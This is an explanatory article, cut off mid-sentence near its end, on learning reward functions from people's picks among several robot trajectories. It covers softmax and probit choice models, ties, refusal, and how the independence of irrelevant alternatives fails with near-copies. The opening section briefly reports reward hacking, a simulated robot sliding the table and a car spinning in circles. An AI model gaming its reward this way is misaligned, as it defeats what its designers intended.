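# Best-of-many choice queries: learning a reward function by asking people to pick the best of several trajectories

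## Learning a reward function from people's choices

In a best-of-many choice query, a person sees several possible behaviours of a robot or other AI system and picks the best one. A program called the learner uses the answer to infer the person's reward function, which assigns higher numbers to behaviours the person likes more. The system can then plan or train to achieve a high number. Robotics researchers developed the query, but learning from comparisons is also the basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to fine-tune large language models.

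### Why comparisons

Designers usually write the reward function themselves, but a system maximises that function as written, even when it differs from what they intended. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) describes two cases from simulation. A robot with a simple reward for sliding a block along a table learned to slide the whole table, and a car rewarded for high speed on a highway learned to spin in circles. This is usually called reward hacking. Designers often add intermediate rewards so that the system has something to learn from before it first succeeds, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains that this can make the problem worse, because the system may collect those rewards and never do the task. For a household robot or a car in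 a busy city, it is hard to say what the full reward function would be.

An alternative is inverse reinforcement learning, which takes demonstrations of a task and infers a reward function that would explain them. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, demonstrations do not reliably determine the reward function, they require someone who can already do the task well, and the resulting system has difficulty outperforming the demonstrator. People also often demonstrate something other than what they would want from a machine. Driving is the standard example. Basu and colleagues found in 2017 that people want an autonomous car to drive less aggressively than they drive themselves.

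A more mundane problem is that robot arms are hard to steer by remote control. Palan and colleagues had 15 people train a physical arm with seven degrees of freedom to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. Each person used two systems. One learned from five demonstrations given through a keyboard, and the other learned from one demonstration and 15 pairwise comparisons. Many participants struggled with the controls. Participants overall favoured the system with comparisons by a statistically significant margin when asked afterwards which robot did the task better and which system they would rather use again (p = 0.02 on both questions).

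That is decent evidence against relying on demonstrations alone, though it does not isolate the effect of comparisons, since the better system also used a demonstration. The researchers had chosen the amounts of data so that a simulated teacher would do about equally well with either system, which suggests that the quality of the human demonstrations accounted for much of the difference. Some of the difference arose because the demonstration-only robot often learned to give too much weight to avoiding collisions, and in a test layout with the obstacle closer it sometimes made no attempt to reach the goal. Participants did not rate the system with comparisons as easier to use.

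A demonstration supplies an action at every time step, while a comparison supplies only one verdict on whole behaviours. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, in *APReL*, which introduces a software library for this kind of learning, give the example of a car that speeds up at an intersection and a car that slows down. Asking which is better yields at most one bit of information, the amount in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. The learner therefore needs many questions, which is a reason to show people more than two options at a time.

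### Trajectories, rewards and beliefs

In an invented example, a robot moves among people in some default way. The learner can show four changes to this default: the robot goes faster (A), goes slower (B), keeps more distance from people (C), or keeps less distance (D).

Each of these is a trajectory, a finite sequence of states and actions, $\xi = ((s_t, a_t))_{t=0}^{T}$. Trajectory A is the step-by-step record of the robot crossing the room at higher speed. The person usually watches the robot move, either on video or directly.

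The learner works with a feature vector $\Phi(\xi)$, which summarizes the trajectory $\xi$ by the numbers that matter for the reward. Here those numbers are the change in speed and the change in distance, so A has the feature vector (1, 0), B has (−1, 0), C has (0, 1) and D has (0, −1).

A linear reward function multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

$$R(\xi) = w \cdot \Phi(\xi)$$

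Somebody with reward weights $w = (1, 0)$ gives A a reward of 1, B a reward of −1, and C and D a reward of 0. Researchers in this area mostly assume that the features are known and learn only $w$. Bıyık (2022) explains in his doctoral thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, that the reward function has such a simple form because the Bayesian calculation becomes infeasible as the number of parameters grows. But if the person cares about something no feature measures, such as noise, no number of answers will add it to the reward function.

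The belief $b(w)$ is the learner's probability distribution over the reward weights. In the example there are four kinds of user, each valuing exactly one of the four changes. Their weights are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the belief starts at one quarter on each. In practice, the weights can take any value in a continuous range. Palan and colleagues start with a uniform belief over all weight vectors of length at most 1. If they have a demonstration, they use it to narrow the belief before asking any questions.

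A Bayesian update revises the belief after an answer. If $Q^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th question and $q^{(i)}$ the trajectory that the person picked, then

$$b^{i}(w) \propto P(q^{(i)} \mid Q^{(i)}, w)\; b^{i-1}(w)$$

The learner multiplies the old probability of each candidate set of weights by the chance that a person with those weights would have given this answer, then rescales the results so they sum to one. Suppose the learner shows A and C and the person picks A. If people never make mistakes, two kinds of user could have made this choice. The user who likes speed wants A itself, while the user who wants the robot closer picks A to avoid C, which moves it further away. The learner now assigns a probability of one half to each of these two and zero to the rest.

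If instead every kind of user gives the right answer only nine times in ten, the same pick leaves a probability of 45% on each of those two and 5% on each of the others. No probability drops to zero, so later answers can still overturn the result. The formula assumes that each answer depends only on the person's weights and the current question, which doesn't hold if she gets tired or changes her mind during the session.

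Entropy measures how uncertain a belief is:

$$H(b) = -\sum_{w} b(w) \log_2 b(w)$$

With four equally likely users, the entropy is 2 bits, as much uncertainty as two fair coin flips. It falls to 1 bit after the error-free pick of A over C, but only to about 1.47 bits if the person picking is right nine times in ten. A question's information gain is the expected fall in entropy, averaged over the possible answers.

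### The query and where it came from

Bıyık defines a query as a set of robot trajectories, $Q = \{\xi_1, \ldots, \xi_{|Q|}\}$. The person's answer, $q \in Q$, is the trajectory that best fits what she wants, meaning the one with the highest reward under her reward function. The number of trajectories, $|Q|$, is more often written $K$, and a pairwise comparison is the case $K = 2$. In the strict form of the query, the person must pick one of the trajectories.

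Researchers in this area don't believe that people always pick the trajectory with the highest reward, as the definition literally implies. The learner therefore needs a separate model of how people choose, most often the softmax choice model, in which people are more likely to pick better trajectories but have some chance of picking worse ones.

Learning from comparisons of behaviour predates best-of-many queries. Kaufmann and colleagues trace it to 2011, when Akrour and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning. According to the APReL paper, the work that led to best-of-many choices began with Sadigh and colleagues in 2017. They assumed that the reward was linear in known features, and their learner computed which pair of behaviours would be most useful to ask about before each question. It selected pairs by volume removal, which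 favours questions whose possible answers the learner predicts are about equally likely.

The same account credits two 2019 papers, one by Palan and colleagues and *The Green Choice* by Bıyık, Lazar and colleagues, with extending volume removal from pairs to the best of $K$. The credit is fair mathematically, but neither paper is quite what a reader would expect from it. Palan and colleagues give the probability of picking one trajectory out of $n$, but object that updating on the single pick would be "wasting a lot of information", and ask people for a full ranking instead. In their simulations, with three and five options, picking the best is the baseline that ranking is meant to beat.

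*The Green Choice* has people pick one of several ways to travel. Bıyık and colleagues wanted to set road prices that would reduce congestion, so they needed to know how travellers trade time against money. Twenty-one people each answered 40 questions, choosing each time among four roads, with their prices and delays, and walking. The results carry over only partly to robot trajectories, because comparing a few prices and travel times on a page differs from watching five videos of a robot and remembering the first by the time the last one ends.

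*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) combined these pieces into a common framework called DemPref, short for demonstrations and preferences. In each query, the person picks one of a set of $K$ trajectories, and the learner updates its belief using the Bayesian rule above. The learner chooses the next set by information gain instead of volume removal. If demonstrations are used, they are collected first. The paper proves that under its model of how people demonstrate, this order yields at least as much information as asking first and collecting demonstrations later.

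The formulas hold for any $K \ge 2$, but the experiments that accompany them use pairs, as do those that accompany the same definition in Bıyık's thesis. These experiments therefore don't test the formulas for $K > 2$.

### Questions that look similar

Several other types of query ask people to compare trajectories, and results for one type do not necessarily hold for another. Bıyık covers most of them. In a ranking query, the person orders all $K$ trajectories, so the answer also shows how the trajectories below the best one compare. In a weak pairwise comparison, the person sees two trajectories and can either pick one or answer "About Equal" if they see no real difference.

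With a slider, people rate how much better one of two trajectories is, on a scale from −1 to 1. In one example from the thesis, a robot serves a drink, and the customer may care about both which drink it is and whether the arm passes over the stove. By only choosing between two deliveries, the customer cannot express a mild preference that combines these concerns. Bıyık restricts the slider to pairs because it would be impractical with more options.

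A hierarchical query is a chain of choices. The person picks a favourite trajectory, and the next set of trajectories starts from the state where that favourite ended. These queries are meant for preferences that depend on what has just happened, as when a driver wants a more cautious car after a near miss. In ordinary best-of-many choice queries, the next set doesn't depend on where the last favourite ended, although the learner may well use earlier answers to decide what to show.

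Best-of-many choice queries differ from best-of-N sampling, in which a model, typically a language model, produces $N$ outputs and the program keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. Best-of-N sampling uses an existing reward function to select an output, whereas a best-of-many choice query uses a person's choice to learn the reward function.

### The argument for larger sets

The argument for showing people more than two trajectories at a time is that each answer gives more information, so fewer questions are needed, which makes larger sets better. This argument depends on four premises.

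Premise 1: A choice among more options carries more information about the reward weights.

Premise 2: The learner's choice model reads that information correctly.

Premise 3: People pick the best of many trajectories as reliably as they pick the better of two.

Premise 4: The extra effort of judging a larger set is smaller than the effort saved by answering fewer questions.

Conclusion: Larger sets are better.

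In the robot example, a person who never errs and sees all four trajectories at once reveals her type with a single pick, which provides the full 2 bits. Pairwise comparisons take two questions. After she picks A over C, the learner still has to ask about A and D to find out whether she prefers speed or wants the robot closer. Bıyık and colleagues give the same maximum for their road choices, 2 bits from four options. They add that later questions can yield much less, because by then the learner already knows most of what there is to know.

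A learner can also misinterpret people's answers, as one case in the road study suggests. After asking each person 40 questions, the researchers used the fitted choice models to predict traffic on five new road networks. On four of them, the predicted flow was close to what the same people's later choices produced. On the fifth, where the distances were short, the model predicted 1.66 cars per second, but people's choices produced 1.04 because most preferred to walk. The researchers attributed the error to learned reward functions that got the choice probabilities wrong. One miss in five is not a serious failure, but it occurred even though each question offered five options and people appeared to take the questions seriously.

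How reliably people answer depends on what the options are as well as how many there are. Bıyık and colleagues' DemPref paper gives the example of a car whose only information is that its owner wants to merge at somewhere between 20 and 30 miles per hour. Asking whether 24.9 or 25.1 is better would split that range in half, but no passenger could answer. Adding more options leaves more room for such near-ties. In the road study, none of the 21 people ever picked a road that was worse than another on price or delay and no better on the other measure. That is reassuring, though this mistake is about the easiest to avoid when both numbers are in plain view.

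Intuition is least reliable on the premise about effort. In the robot example, one question with four options replaces two questions with two options each, and the person watches four clips either way, though with pairs one of the four is a repeat. The larger set saves one wait for the next question and one decision, but the remaining decision is harder.

In the study by Palan and colleagues, each query took about 45 seconds to compute, and several participants complained about the wait. This favours asking fewer questions, at least if a larger set does not take longer to compute. But another participant found it tricky to work out what they were being asked, even with only two options per query. For some systems, the user has to do more than watch the options. Bıyık also describes experiments with a leg exoskeleton, in which the user judges each gait by walking in it, so every option added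 to a set is one more gait to try, and some of them will be uncomfortable.

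## Predicting which of several trajectories a person will choose

An error rate of one in ten is enough to update the learner's belief when the person sees two trajectories, but not when she sees four. If the robot shows A, B, C and D together and the person values speed, the update also depends on how the remaining 10% is divided among the three wrong answers, and the split is probably uneven. She might pick C by mistake, because it differs from A only in keeping more distance from people, but she should rarely pick B, which is slower.

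The Bayesian update therefore needs the choice probability $P(q \mid Q, w)$ for every option in the set. For any one person these probabilities add up to one. After the answer arrives, the learner holds $q$ fixed and varies $w$, and statisticians then call the same expression the likelihood. It measures how well each candidate set of weights would have predicted the answer. Bıyık points out that the update accepts any model that supplies these probabilities. The formula for the softmax choice model is

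$$P(\xi_k \mid Q, w) = \frac{\exp(\beta R(\xi_k))}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(\beta R(\xi_j))}$$

The rationality coefficient $\beta$ scales the reward. With $\beta = 1$, a user who values speed assigns rewards of 1, −1, 0 and 0 to A, B, C and D. Their exponentials are 2.72, 0.37, 1 and 1, which add up to 5.09. The model therefore predicts that she picks A with probability 0.53, C and D with probability 0.20 each, and B with probability 0.07.

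### Where the softmax formula comes from

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the formula in 1959 from an assumption about how choices from large and small sets are related. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) gives a formal statement of this assumption, Luce's choice axiom. If $T$ is a smaller set inside $S$, and $a$ is an option in $T$, then

$$p(a, S) = p(a, T)\; p(T, S)$$

The probability of choosing $a$ from the full set equals the probability of choosing some trajectory in $T$ from the full set, times the probability of choosing $a$ from $T$ alone. The speed user picks A or B from all four trajectories with probability 0.61. If she sees only those two, she picks A with probability 0.88. Multiplying gives 0.53, her probability of picking A from all four.

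The axiom is equivalent to independence of irrelevant alternatives, the property that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is in the set. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) defines these odds as the number of times people choose the first option divided by the number of times they choose the second.

The softmax formula follows in a few steps. Take any option as a reference and let $v(a)$ be the odds of $a$ against it in a pairwise comparison. Under the axiom these odds stay the same in every larger set, so the choice probabilities in any set are proportional to $v$. They must add up to one, which gives

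$$p(a, S) = \frac{v(a)}{\sum_{b \in S} v(b)}$$

Luce also assumed that every option has some chance of being chosen. Each $v(a)$ is therefore positive and can be written as $e^{u(a)}$ for some score $u(a)$, which makes the choice probabilities a softmax of the scores.

Luce's argument establishes only that such a score exists. The people who build the learner also assume that the score is $\beta$ times a reward and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

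The economist Daniel McFadden later derived the same formula from a different starting point, in work published in 1974. In his version the person always picks the option with the highest value, but that value includes a random term:

$$U_k = \beta R(\xi_k) + \varepsilon_k$$

Each $\varepsilon_k$ is an independent draw from a Gumbel distribution, which is shaped like a lopsided bell curve. The probability of a draw below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x})$. The standard deviation of this noise is about 1.28, which with $\beta = 1$ is larger than the difference in reward between A and C for the speed user.

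Benavoli and Azzimonti (2024), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, work through the proof. Write $u_j$ for $\beta R(\xi_j)$ and suppose that option $k$ turns out to have the value $t$. A rival $j$ falls below $t$ with probability $\exp(-e^{u_j - t})$. Because the draws are independent, the probability that all rivals fall below $t$ is the product of these terms. Multiplying this by the probability density of $t$ and integrating over all values of $t$ gives

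$$P(\xi_k \mid Q, w) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{u_k - t} \exp\Big(-e^{-t} \sum_j e^{u_j}\Big)\, dt = \frac{e^{u_k}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Models use Gumbel noise mainly because this integral then has a simple answer, not because anyone claims to have found such noise in people. *An equilibrium approach to modelling social interaction* (2009) gives the reason as essentially analytical convenience, and *Gibbs Sampling with People* (2020) justifies the choice on the grounds that Gumbel noise approximates normal noise and is easier to work with.

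It is less clear what the noise represents. *Gibbs Sampling with People* lists errors of perception and thought within one person, but also differences in taste between people. In a robot query, the noise could also include the effect of things the person sees but the features omit, such as a jerky wrist movement. The choice would then look random to the learner even though the person made no mistake.

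With two options the softmax becomes

$$P(\xi_1 \mid \{\xi_1, \xi_2\}, w) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\beta\,(R(\xi_1) - R(\xi_2))\big)}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model for pairwise comparisons that dates from 1952. Under it, the speed user picks A over B with probability 0.88 and A over C with probability 0.73. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-of-many version as an easy extension of this model.

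### Updating the belief after one answer

Suppose the learner shows all four trajectories and the person picks A. If the learner initially assigns probability one quarter to each kind of user, a Bayesian update gives the following probabilities.

| What the user values | Belief before | Probability of picking A | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More speed | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.134 | 0.53 |
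| Less speed | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.018 | 0.07 |
| More distance | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.049 | 0.20 |
| Less distance | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.049 | 0.20 |

The last column matches the third only because this example is symmetric and the third column happens to add up to one.

If she never made mistakes, this answer would have settled whether she values speed. Because the learner allows for mistakes, it is still only slightly more likely than not that she does. If she picks A again from the same four trajectories, and her second answer is independent of her first, the probability that she values speed rises to 0.78. That independence is doubtful for an exact repeat, because people remember their answers.

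### The rationality coefficient

A person with a given reward function may choose decisively or erratically, depending on $\beta$. The log-odds of choosing one option over another are $\beta$ times the difference in their rewards. *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility* (2026), which uses the same model for choices between gambles, calls $\beta$ a precision parameter. It is also known as an inverse temperature. At $\beta = 0$ the person picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows without limit, the probability that she picks the option with the highest reward approaches 1. For the speed user, the probabilities change with $\beta$ as follows.

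| $\beta$ | Picks A from four | Picks C from four | Picks B from four | Picks A over B in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.998 |

A learner that assumes too high a value of $\beta$ will put too much weight on each answer. If the true value is 1 and the learner assumes 3, one pick of A from the four trajectories raises its probability that the person is a speed user to 0.91. But a speed user actually picks another trajectory 47% of the time, and the learner is then 91% sure of the wrong kind of user after a single question. Later answers will usually correct this, but it takes more of them than it should. The formula also uses the same $\beta$ for every set size, although people may choose less reliably as $K$ grows.

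We can't estimate $\beta$ separately from the scale of the reward weights, because $\beta$ and $w$ enter the formula only as the product $\beta w$. Someone with weights (1, 0) and $\beta = 2$ gives every answer with the same probability as someone with weights (2, 0) and $\beta = 1$. More answers therefore can't distinguish a person with strong preferences who chooses carelessly from one with weak preferences who chooses carefully.

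The usual remedy is to fix the scale by convention. If the learner requires $w$ to have length exactly 1, it can estimate $\beta$ from how consistent the answers are. In the DemPref paper, Bıyık and colleagues instead allow any weight vector of length at most 1 and leave $\beta$ out of the choice formula, which amounts to setting it to 1. The length of $w$ then plays the role of $\beta$, and a short vector describes an erratic person.

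Restricting the vector to length 1 also limits how reliable a person the model can describe, and the limit depends on the units the designer uses for speed and distance. In the robot example, no vector of length 1 can make the rewards of A and B differ by more than 2, so the model cannot describe anyone who picks the better of the two more than 88% of the time. Doubling all the feature values would raise the limit to 98%.

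The scale of the rewards doesn't affect planning, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best trajectory unchanged. Bıyık and colleagues therefore score their simulations by the angle between the learned and true weights, which doesn't depend on the weights' length. But the scale matters when the learner combines choices with other evidence. In most of their experiments, they give demonstrations a coefficient of 0.02, so the same difference in reward counts fifty times as much in a choice as in a demonstration.

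### Finding the weights that fit best

With a linear reward, the logarithm of the likelihood has a convenient shape. For one answer it is

$$\log P(\xi_k \mid Q, w) = \beta\, w \cdot \Phi(\xi_k) - \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp\big(\beta\, w \cdot \Phi(\xi_j)\big)$$

The first term is linear in $w$. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials of linear functions is convex, so subtracting it leaves a concave function, which never curves upwards. The second derivative confirms this, since it equals $-\beta^2$ times the covariance matrix of the features under the predicted choice probabilities, and a variance cannot be negative. The sum of the log-likelihoods of many independent answers is also concave.

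Every local maximum of a concave function is also a global maximum, so gradient ascent from any starting point will find the best-fitting weights if they exist. The gradient is $\beta$ times the difference between the chosen trajectory's feature vector and the average feature vector the model predicted. At weights of (1, 0), the model predicts an average of (0.46, 0) for the four robot trajectories. If the person picks A, whose features are (1, 0), the difference is (0.54, 0), so the update raises the weight on speed in proportion to 0.54.

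Even with a linear reward, fitting the weights can fail in two ways. If the person picks A every time, larger weights on speed always fit better and the log-likelihood has no maximum, which is one practical reason to limit the length of $w$. If no query includes trajectories that differ in distance, the log-likelihood doesn't change with the weight on distance, so the answers provide no information about that weight.

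Concavity holds for any number of options, but it generally fails when the reward is a neural network. It also fails when answers come from several people with different preferences and the learner doesn't know who gave which answer. Myers and colleagues study this case with a robot that has to put a banana on one of three shelves, where users disagree about the right shelf. Their model contains several reward functions, each with its own probability of having produced an answer. Swapping the labels of two reward functions leaves the likelihood unchanged, so any maximum where the two functions differ has a second, equally high maximum with the labels swapped.

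### Normal noise and the probit model

An obvious alternative is to replace the Gumbel noise with normal noise, as the psychologist L. L. Thurstone did for pairs in 1927. If each trajectory's noise is independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability of picking the first of two is

$$P(\xi_1 \mid \{\xi_1, \xi_2\}, w) = G\left(\frac{R(\xi_1) - R(\xi_2)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $G$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This is the probit model, and Bıyık uses it for pairwise comparisons in part of his thesis. Here $\sigma$ does the job of $1/\beta$, and choices cannot separate it from the scale of the reward either.

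For pairs, the two kinds of noise give similar predictions unless the difference in reward is large. With $\beta = 1$ in the softmax and the same noise variance in the probit model, a person facing a reward difference of 6 picks the worse trajectory about once in 400 choices under the softmax and about once in 2,100 under the probit model. A single accidental wrong answer to an easy question therefore distorts a probit learner's belief more. In the exoskeleton work Bıyık describes, the researchers switched to the logistic form that underlies Bradley-Terry because its heavier tails worked better in practice.

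The probit model has an advantage when the reward has no fixed formula and the learner represents it as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Benavoli and Azzimonti show that the updated belief then has an exact expression, which it lacks under the logistic model. They also warn that the common approximation of this belief by a symmetric normal distribution is inaccurate, because the true distribution is skewed. Bıyık uses this approximation for speed.

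The probit model is much harder to use with more than two options. The person picks trajectory $k$ only if she rates it above all $K - 1$ others. The learner can't calculate the probability of this by multiplying the pairwise probabilities, because the same noise on trajectory $k$ enters every comparison. If the person overrates a trajectory when she compares it with one alternative, she is likely to overrate it against the others too. For example, if three trajectories are equally good, each wins any pairwise comparison half the time. Multiplying gives each a one-quarter chance of being picked from the three, but by symmetry the chance is one third.

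The correct probability is an integral over the $K - 1$ noise differences and generally has no closed formula. In one set of simulations, Bıyık and colleagues had the learner scan 500,000 candidate pairs before each question. Testing each pair on only 100 sampled weight vectors would require 50 million choice probabilities per question. With sets of five trajectories, it would require at least 200 million, each a four-dimensional integral instead of a few exponentials.

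This comparison slightly overstates how much computation normal noise requires. When the noise is independent across trajectories, the learner can fix the noisy value of the chosen trajectory and multiply the probabilities that each of the others falls below it, as in the Gumbel proof. This leaves only a one-dimensional integral. The full computation is needed only when the noise is correlated, but correlated noise is also the main reason to use multinomial probit, the normal-noise model for several options.

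Suppose two of the five videos show the robot passing a person in almost the same way. If the viewer misjudges the clearance in one, she will probably misjudge it in the other. Correlated normal noise can represent this, while the standard softmax treats the two errors as independent. But someone has to specify the correlations. Economists can estimate them for a fixed list of options such as car, bus and train. A robot shows new trajectories in every query, so its designer would need a rule that computes the correlations from the features, and that rule could be wrong.

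### When the person cannot tell two trajectories apart

All these models force a pick. Faced with two nearly identical videos, the person has to guess, and the learner treats the guess as weak evidence of a preference. The "About Equal" answer in a weak pairwise comparison, written $\Upsilon$, avoids this. Bıyık and colleagues' model of it, which builds on a 1977 paper by Krishnan, has a threshold $\delta \ge 0$ for the smallest difference that the person perceives:

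$$P(\xi_1) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(\delta + R(\xi_2) - R(\xi_1))}$$

$$P(\Upsilon) = (e^{2\delta} - 1)\, P(\xi_1)\, P(\xi_2)$$

Swapping the rewards in the formula for $P(\xi_1)$ gives $P(\xi_2)$. In effect, the person chooses a trajectory only if it seems better than the other by more than $\delta$. When $\delta = 0$, the extra answer has probability zero and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

The researchers use $\delta = 1$ in their experiments. Then the speed user who compares A with C picks A half the time, says "About Equal" 38% of the time and picks C 12% of the time. Without the extra answer, she would wrongly pick C 27% of the time. Wrong answers fell in all their simulations, but this is close to guaranteed when the simulated users follow the model. In the accompanying study with real people, participants had to pick a trajectory. People may differ in how readily they call two things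 equal, and the paper includes a version that learns $\delta$ for each user. The researchers say this caused no trouble in practice.

An "About Equal" answer can also be informative. When asked to compare A with B, users who care about speed give this answer 22% of the time, while users who care only about distance give it 46% of the time. The answer therefore raises the probability the learner assigns to the user caring only about distance from 50% to 68%.

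Extending this to larger sets is awkward because, as Bıyık and colleagues remark, the person would have to specify which trajectories she is unsure about. With four options there are 11 possible ties for best, in addition to the four single picks, and with five options there are 26. The ties also do not divide the trajectories into separate groups. A person may be unable to distinguish a robot moving at 1.0 metres per second from one at 1.1, or 1.1 from 1.2, but still see the difference between 1.0 and 1.2.

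A single button for "no clear best" would avoid the long list of answers. Trajectory $k$ is a clear winner if it beats every rival by more than $\delta$. Under Gumbel noise, the probability of this is the softmax with $\delta$ added to every rival's score. The probability of pressing the button is one minus the sum of these probabilities over all trajectories. In the four-option robot example with $\delta = 1$, each of the four kinds of user would press it 51% of the time, because they all have the same rewards in a different order. The learner would therefore get no information from about half of its questions. To learn from a tie in this set, it has to know which trajectories tied.

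### When none of the options is good

"None of these" means something different from "about equal", because a person may easily tell four trajectories apart and still find them all terrible. A forced choice cannot reveal this. Adding the same amount to every reward leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so someone who likes all four trajectories can give exactly the same answers as someone who hates them all.

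The simplest way to model refusal is to treat it as one more option with a reward of its own, $r_0$:

$$P(\text{none} \mid Q, w) = \frac{\exp(\beta r_0)}{\exp(\beta r_0) + \sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(\beta R(\xi_j))}$$

In the robot example, "none of these" could mean that the robot should keep moving in its default way. The default's features are all zero, so $r_0 = 0$ and the learner has nothing extra to estimate. The speed user would then pick A with probability 0.45 and "none of these" with probability 0.16. Similarly, travellers in the road study who disliked all four roads could walk instead.

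If refusal doesn't correspond to any particular behaviour, $r_0$ is an unknown standard of acceptability that differs from person to person, and the learner has to infer it along with the weights. A bigger problem is that people may refuse because the question is hard. The learner would then treat indecision as dislike and avoid trajectories the person would have been happy with. Separate buttons for "none of these" and "I can't tell" would help if people used them as intended.

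The exoskeleton experiments obtain the same information without a refusal option. The user compares each gait with the previous one and also assigns it to a category such as "bad", "neutral" or "good". Bıyık uses the boundary of the lowest category to estimate which gaits to avoid, which he could not have done from comparisons alone.

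## Where the standard choice model fails with several options

If the learner uses the softmax choice model, the second premise of the argument for larger sets rests on the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, write this property as an equality of odds for any two sets $Q$ and $Q'$ that both contain $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$:

$$\frac{P(\xi_1 \mid Q)}{P(\xi_2 \mid Q)} = \frac{P(\xi_1 \mid Q')}{P(\xi_2 \mid Q')}$$

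If the learner only shows the same two trajectories, no choices can violate this equation, because there is no second set to compare. A person who picks A over C 70% of the time fits the softmax model with a reward difference of 0.85 (taking $\beta = 1$), and any other percentage fits some other difference. With three trajectories, the model has only two reward differences to adjust, and they must reproduce her choices from all three as well as from every pair, so her choices can violate the model.

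### Near-copies

Suppose a person likes extra speed and extra distance equally, so she picks A and C equally often when she sees only those two. The learner then adds A′, in which the robot speeds up by almost the same amount as in A. All three rewards are about equal, so the softmax model predicts that she picks each a third of the time. But she may first choose between two kinds of behaviour, a faster robot and a robot that keeps its distance. In that case, she picks C half the time, and A and A′ a quarter of the time each.

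She picks C twice as often as A, so a learner that fits the softmax model to her choices assigns C a reward that is higher by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The robot then gives up speed for distance, even though she doesn't value the distance more than the speed. The model fits her choices from this set of three perfectly, so they don't reveal the error.

More answers make the error worse. Suppose the learner is deciding between the truth, that the person likes A and C equally, and a false hypothesis that C is better by 1. Each time she picks C, the odds in favour of the false hypothesis are multiplied by 1.73, and each time she picks A or A′, they are multiplied by 0.64. She picks C half the time, so every two answers multiply the odds by about 1.10 on average. If the odds start even, after 100 answers they typically stand at about 112 to 1 in favour of the false hypothesis. If the learner had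 asked only about A and C, every two answers would have multiplied the odds by about 0.79 on average, and it would have settled on the truth.

The usual example of this problem comes from transport. In the version in Rodríguez's notes on logit models, travellers choose between a train, a red bus and a blue bus. Suppose half of them take the train and the rest don't care about colour, so a quarter take each bus. If the blue bus stops running, its passengers will presumably switch to the red one, so half the travellers will still take the train and half will take the bus. The softmax model keeps the odds between the train and the red bus at two to one, so it predicts that two thirds will take the train. The economist Gérard Debreu raised the objection in 1960, in a review of Luce's book, using recordings of Debussy and Beethoven instead of buses.

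A city can't easily change which buses it has, but the designer of a learner can choose which trajectories to show and so can avoid pairing near-copies such as A and A′. This works less well for trajectories that are only somewhat alike, and the more trajectories a set contains, the harder it is to keep them all far apart.

### Answers from several people

This error can occur even when every user has a fixed preference. Suppose 60% of users always want speed and 40% always want distance. When offered A and C, 60% pick A. When offered A, A′ and C, the speed users split evenly between the two fast trajectories, so A and A′ get 30% each and C gets 40%. The softmax model now ranks C first, although most users prefer A to C. The example is adapted from Xu and colleagues, who used text messages instead of trajectories.

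They also prove a result that shows how the risk grows with the size of the set. Let $p$ be the share of people in the majority and $\zeta$ the share of options, across all queries, that are of the kind the majority likes. Each person is indifferent among options of the kind she likes, and the program draws the options at random. With enough data, the learner favours the minority's kind whenever

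$$p < \frac{\zeta - \zeta^K}{1 - \zeta^K - (1-\zeta)^K}$$

For $K = 2$ the right-hand side is always one half, so the majority wins. If 80% of the options are of the majority's kind, the threshold is 60% with three options and 66% with four, and it approaches 80% as the number of options per set grows. The learner is therefore more likely to get the ranking wrong when most of the options it shows are of the kind most people prefer.

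Xu and colleagues tested this on text, using the single prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?". GPT-3.5 supplied short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, with instructions to look for an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one otherwise. A reward model trained on 800 queries with one answer from each model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs, but one trained on 800 queries with one short answer and three informative ones did worse than guessing. The simulated annotators still picked an informative answer about 70% of the time, but they spread those picks over three answers, so each got about 23%, compared with 30% for the short one.

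The researchers built the two groups into the data, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but does not show how common such data are. They suggest that breaking each choice into pairwise comparisons might be more robust, but this would not help in the example with 60% speed users. C beats A in 40% of the answers and A beats C in only 30%, so C still ranks above A.

When many people answer, adding a near-copy of one option can change which option ranks first, even with true pairwise comparisons. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) studies the standard way of fitting one reward function to everybody's comparisons. This method ranks options by their average win rate against all the others, so near-copies of a rival change an option's average. Suppose 70% of people rank A above C above B, and 30% rank C above B above A. A wins 70% of its comparisons with each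 rival. C wins 30% against A and 100% against B, an average of 65%, so A ranks first. Adding a near-copy of B leaves A at 70% but raises C to 77%, so C ranks first.

The proposed remedy gives less weight to options that resemble others. In a case study with answers and annotations from language models, adding near-copies changed the standard reward function significantly more than the weighted one. A robot that learns from a single owner, though, avoids the problem with pairwise comparisons but not with larger sets.

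### Models that account for similarity

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, divide each trajectory's softmax weight by its total similarity to everything in the set. For a query with $K$ trajectories their model becomes

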